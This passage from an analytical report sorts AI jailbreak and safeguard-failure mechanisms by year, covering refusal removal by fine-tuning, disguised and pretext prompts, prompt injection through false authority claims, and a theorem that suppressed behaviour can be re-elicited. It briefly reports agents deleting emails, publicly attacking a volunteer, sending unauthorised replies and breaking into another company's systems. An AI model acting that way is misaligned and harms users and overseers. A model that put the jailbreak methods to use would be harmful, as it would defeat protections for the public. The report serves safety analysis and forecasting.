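The measurements above mostly count jailbreaks without separating them by mechanism. FAR.AI's combinations, for instance, can mix a disguise with a false pretext. The table arranges individual cases by year to show which mechanisms return. "Use" marks a failure or alteration outside a test, "Test" marks one that researchers or investigators produced deliberately, and a dash means the evidence collected here includes no case.

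| Mechanism | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Test: ten examples undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals | Test: modified attacks defeat "durable" open-weight safeguards | Use: thousands of altered open-weight models online | Test: data that passed screening misaligns a research model |
| Change or conflict in instructions or product | Test: a replaced system prompt weakens GPT-4's refusals | – | Use: edits to Grok's prompt | Use: an agent loses a rule and deletes emails |
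| Disguised input | Test: encoded requests to GPT-4 | Test: requests reworded in the past tense | Test: public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers | Test: paraphrased prompts in Cisco's study |
| False pretext | Test: role play with GPT-4 | – | Use: spies pose as security testers | Test: GAO gets attack plans from four chatbots |
| Gain in capability | Test: GPT-4 reads codes that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not | Test: longer prompts make a new attack possible | – | Test: jailbreaks degrade stronger models' answers less |
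| Unfamiliar situation | Use: Bing's chatbot in long sessions | – | Use: ChatGPT in long conversations | Use: an agent publicly attacks a volunteer who rejected its code |

Three of the four gaps are in 2024, a year for which the evidence is thin. False pretexts worked in both 2023 and 2025, so they are unlikely to have stopped working in between. Entries from real use rise from one in 2023 to four in 2025, but this does not show that failures became more common, because far more people were using these products and reporting problems.

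Further training is the most persistent failure mechanism, appearing in every year. AISI reports that removing refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources. Filtering pretraining data may eventually change this, but the evidence so far comes from small models.

False pretexts also recur. Role play that fooled GPT-4 in 2023 may do little against a current model, but GAO still used pretexts successfully on all four chatbots in 2026. Better training does not let a classifier verify a user's purpose. Blocking a category of request regardless of purpose probably makes pretexts harder to use, though no study has measured by how much.

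Failures in unfamiliar situations recur, but the situations change. In 2023 these failures occurred in long chats, and by 2026 they also occurred when agents worked alone or in teams. Each time models start doing something new, they encounter situations that earlier safety training did not cover, so fixing the old failures does not prevent new ones. Long conversations are also still unsafe. Conley and Chang tested 15 models and found that attacks over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model.

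Disguised input has become much harder to use against the best-defended products, judging by Anthropic's tests of its successive classifier designs. AISI's comparison on biological misuse supports this, although AISI did not publish which mechanisms its attacks used. How much harder it has become depends more on the company and the subject than on the year. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both current models in July 2026, and FAR.AI broke both with known kinds of attack.

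Attacks on a model's instructions seem to be getting harder as well. GPT-6 Sol resisted nearly all prompt injections in OpenAI's tests, but the size of the improvement is unknown without comparable tests of earlier models. Operator mistakes fall under the same mechanism but depend on how carefully a company reviews its changes. Grok's repeated failures show that one company had a problem in 2025, but nobody publishes the number of system prompt edits that cause no trouble, so we can't tell whether such mistakes are becoming rarer across the industry.

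Gains in capability are the hardest mechanism to judge. A study has to compare an old model with a new one under the same safeguards, but companies usually change the model and the safeguards at the same time. The table may also understate the importance of capability gains, because they can contribute to failures listed under another mechanism, as with encoded requests.

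## What does the record predict about the next models?

Most of the six mechanisms have produced failures in successive model generations, but whether they will keep doing so depends on the cause. If every trained model has some prompt that defeats its safeguards, failures will continue whatever developers do. If the cause is that developers have spent too little on defences, spending more could make failures rare.

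### A proof that suppressed behaviour can return

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a mathematical case that failure is permanent. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt also changes the weights. Text more typical of the bad source makes the model more likely to continue as that source would.

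Suppose each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by e^β on average. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt of about

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source. They score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is the remaining gap on that scale.

The required prompt grows only logarithmically as α shrinks, so suppressing a behaviour further helps little. If α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making α a million times smaller raises that to about eight. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour also makes the required prompt longer, but doesn't rule out such a prompt. Only a behaviour with zero probability falls outside the theorem.

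The proof makes two strong assumptions, that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes and that the bad source behaves badly after every possible prompt. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model to check this. Wolf and colleagues used fine-tuned stand-ins for them in tests on Llama 2 and found that a few sentences were enough to change the attitudes it expressed. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) provides some independent support, since a related formula accurately predicted when examples in a prompt would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed.

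This result is still far from a practical attack on a commercial product. The theorem concerns the model's next sentence, whereas a weapons plan needs many correct ones. It limits the length of the prompt but not the work of finding it, and it doesn't account for classifiers or account monitoring. Ball and colleagues' theorem on filters covers part of what is missing, under its own assumptions.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a less formal argument about agents. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, but the email looks the same either way. A rule against trusting such claims would also block genuine approvals. The argument depends on the agent having no way to check. If the software can look up the approval in a reliable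 record, this particular lie will fail.

### The case for investment

FAR.AI is more optimistic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because the necessary defences already exist.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, came to a similar view after a decade of work on attacks against AI systems, during much of which he argued that attackers had the advantage. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he says defenders now seem to have the advantage in one area, preventing detailed help with harmful requests over many messages. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing a single label, but to get a harmful plan, the attacker needs the model to understand the goal and cooperate for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing.

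Gleave estimates that experts need weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models. Developers can then retrain a classifier fairly cheaply, so the jailbreak may not work for long. Suppose a jailbreak costs $20,000 to find and is worth $500 a day to an attacker. The attacker breaks even after 40 days, so a fix within a week makes the attack unprofitable. If a more capable model raises the value to $5,000 a day, the attacker breaks even after four days, and a fix that takes a week comes too late. Gleave also expects attackers to put in more effort as models improve.

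Experiments on model size offer some support to both sides. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave, trained models of up to about 12 billion parameters to resist attacks (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024). At every size, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend.

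*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on one of the same model families. The computing power needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the model's size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. That is encouraging, but Canale also proves that under some conditions trends in small models can understate the growth in large ones. Training matters more than size, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models were not consistently harder to break across types of attack.

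The two views are mostly compatible. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt that elicits harmful answers exists, while Gleave argues that finding and using it can cost too much for most attackers. Web browsers likewise always contain undiscovered flaws, but most people can use them safely. Gleave also favours filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. The theorem would still apply if the model kept even a slight tendency to give harmful answers, but a prompt that got past its safety training would elicit less information about dangerous subjects.

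The main dispute is over whether developers can make attacks more difficult as fast as the attacks become more valuable. That looks achievable for biological weapons, where developers can block a wide range of requests without losing much business. It is much harder in cybersecurity, because coding is a large part of what customers pay for and defensive work looks like offensive work. Gleave gives the example of an OpenAI test agent that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because closed models refused to help.

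### What the public record leaves out

Any forecast based on past failures is limited by an incomplete record, because many failures never become public. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results.

Dramatic public failures are also easier to count than quiet ones. Anyone could see Grok's antisemitic posts on a social network, but a bad answer in a private chat may have only one witness. Suppose 1,000 private failures occur and 1% become known, while 50 public failures occur and 80% become known. The record would then contain 10 private failures and 40 public ones, so the rarer kind would look four times as common. Davies describes a similar confusion about jailbreaks, which look easy in social media posts and very hard in some company papers.

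Tests that only replay old attacks distort the record in the other direction. They make defences look better than they are, which can make predictions too optimistic. In one experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the assistant succeeded 96.7% of the time.

Researchers who find a serious flaw may have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete channels for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both require researchers to join a reward programme and sign a confidentiality agreement that can cover even flaws the company has fixed. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity requires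 no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, without direct evidence, that companies may stay silent because they fear creating records that could help someone sue them.

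Both writers look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit if people who do this work were treated better. Their complaint about secrecy is still convincing because they quote the programmes' own terms. The secrecy also means that the most dangerous jailbreaks are probably underrepresented in the public record, since a responsible researcher will not post one and may not be free to discuss it later.

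One proposal is for an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. Software security has had a coordinator of this kind since 1988. Forecasters currently lack these figures for AI, so they can predict more reliably whether a type of failure will occur than how often.

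### Six conditional forecasts

The forecasts in the table run to the end of 2027. They are inferences from the cases and experiments described so far, and the percentages are rough judgements, not calculations.

| Mechanism | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | If a developer releases the weights of a leading model that relies mainly on refusal training, someone will publish a version without most of its refusals within three months | 95% | Three months pass without such a version, despite serious attempts |
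| Change or conflict in instructions or product | If agents keep acting on outside messages without checking their claims, false claims will work better than planted commands in independent, adaptive tests | 80% | Planted commands work at least as well |
| Disguised input | If a leading developer puts layered classifiers around its next main model, outside experts will still find a universal jailbreak that uses disguise | 85% | Experts spend several hundred hours on adaptive attacks and find none |
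| False pretext | If chatbots keep giving dual-use help to unverified users, a repeat of GAO's covert tests will succeed on at least one of the four | 90% | All four withhold a feasible plan for the full 24 working hours |
| Gain in capability | If a new model gains a dangerous ability outside biology, testers will break its safeguards in that field faster than its biology safeguards | 70% | The other field takes at least as long |
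| Unfamiliar situation | If developers give agents a new kind of work, at least one developer will report serious misconduct that its earlier tests missed | 90% | A year of wide use under independent monitoring reveals none |

Most of the percentages are high because the forecasts require only one failure somewhere, so a high percentage is weak evidence of how much harm will follow. If every percentage is right and the forecasts are independent, the chance that all six come true is only about 37%.

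The forecast about further training has the most support, because people have already altered thousands of open-weight models. It does not cover knowledge that the developer filtered out before training, which is much harder to restore. A prediction market, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, gave an 83% chance that a leading open-weight model would reliably resist jailbreaks and prompt injection by 2030. Those attacks work through prompts rather than further training, so both forecasts could be right. But the market figure is old, rests on very few trades, and looks optimistic given that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model.

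For agents, the forecast follows Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's prediction that attackers will move from planted commands to false context as models learn to ignore the commands. In their tests, two classifiers performed close to chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed the user's authority from neutral ones. A model trained to resist prompt injection sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails with false claims, compared with 54.0% for the original model. Confidence in this forecast is only 80% because the training was done on one older open-weight model, and because companies could start checking claims before agents act on them.

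There is an estimated 85% chance that testers will find a universal jailbreak using disguised input in the next models, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. A jailbreak counts as universal here if it meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, so a new jailbreak could take much longer to find, but slower discovery would not count against the forecast. The main doubt is whether the jailbreak will involve disguise, since testers often combine methods and do not always publish them.

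False pretexts should keep working because a conversation contains little proof of who the user is. Users may not even need to lie, since in FAR.AI's tests, once a jailbreak worked, models helped almost as readily when the request openly stated a harmful purpose. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 to use the newest models, which users would lose if they were banned. That would make new accounts expensive without requiring identification, and wide adoption would be a good reason to lower the 90% estimate.

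The forecast about capability depends on timing. Gleave says developers need about a year to build and refine safeguards for a new field, and most of them started with biology. This forecast is the least certain because cybersecurity now gets a lot of attention, and its safeguards could catch up.

Published forecasts about biology estimate the risk of harm itself. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if closed weights, safeguards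 against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material were combined. This supports investing in such measures, but the experts were not relying on the model's safeguards alone.

Agents will probably keep misbehaving in unfamiliar situations because developers cannot test every kind of work in advance. Gleave notes that covering long conversations in training becomes exponentially harder as context windows grow. Developers can better predict rare failures when the work stays the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that used 900 samples to estimate the risk across 90,000, generally to within a factor of ten. It extends a trend from a small set of requests to a larger one, so it helps little when a new product changes what people ask the model to do.
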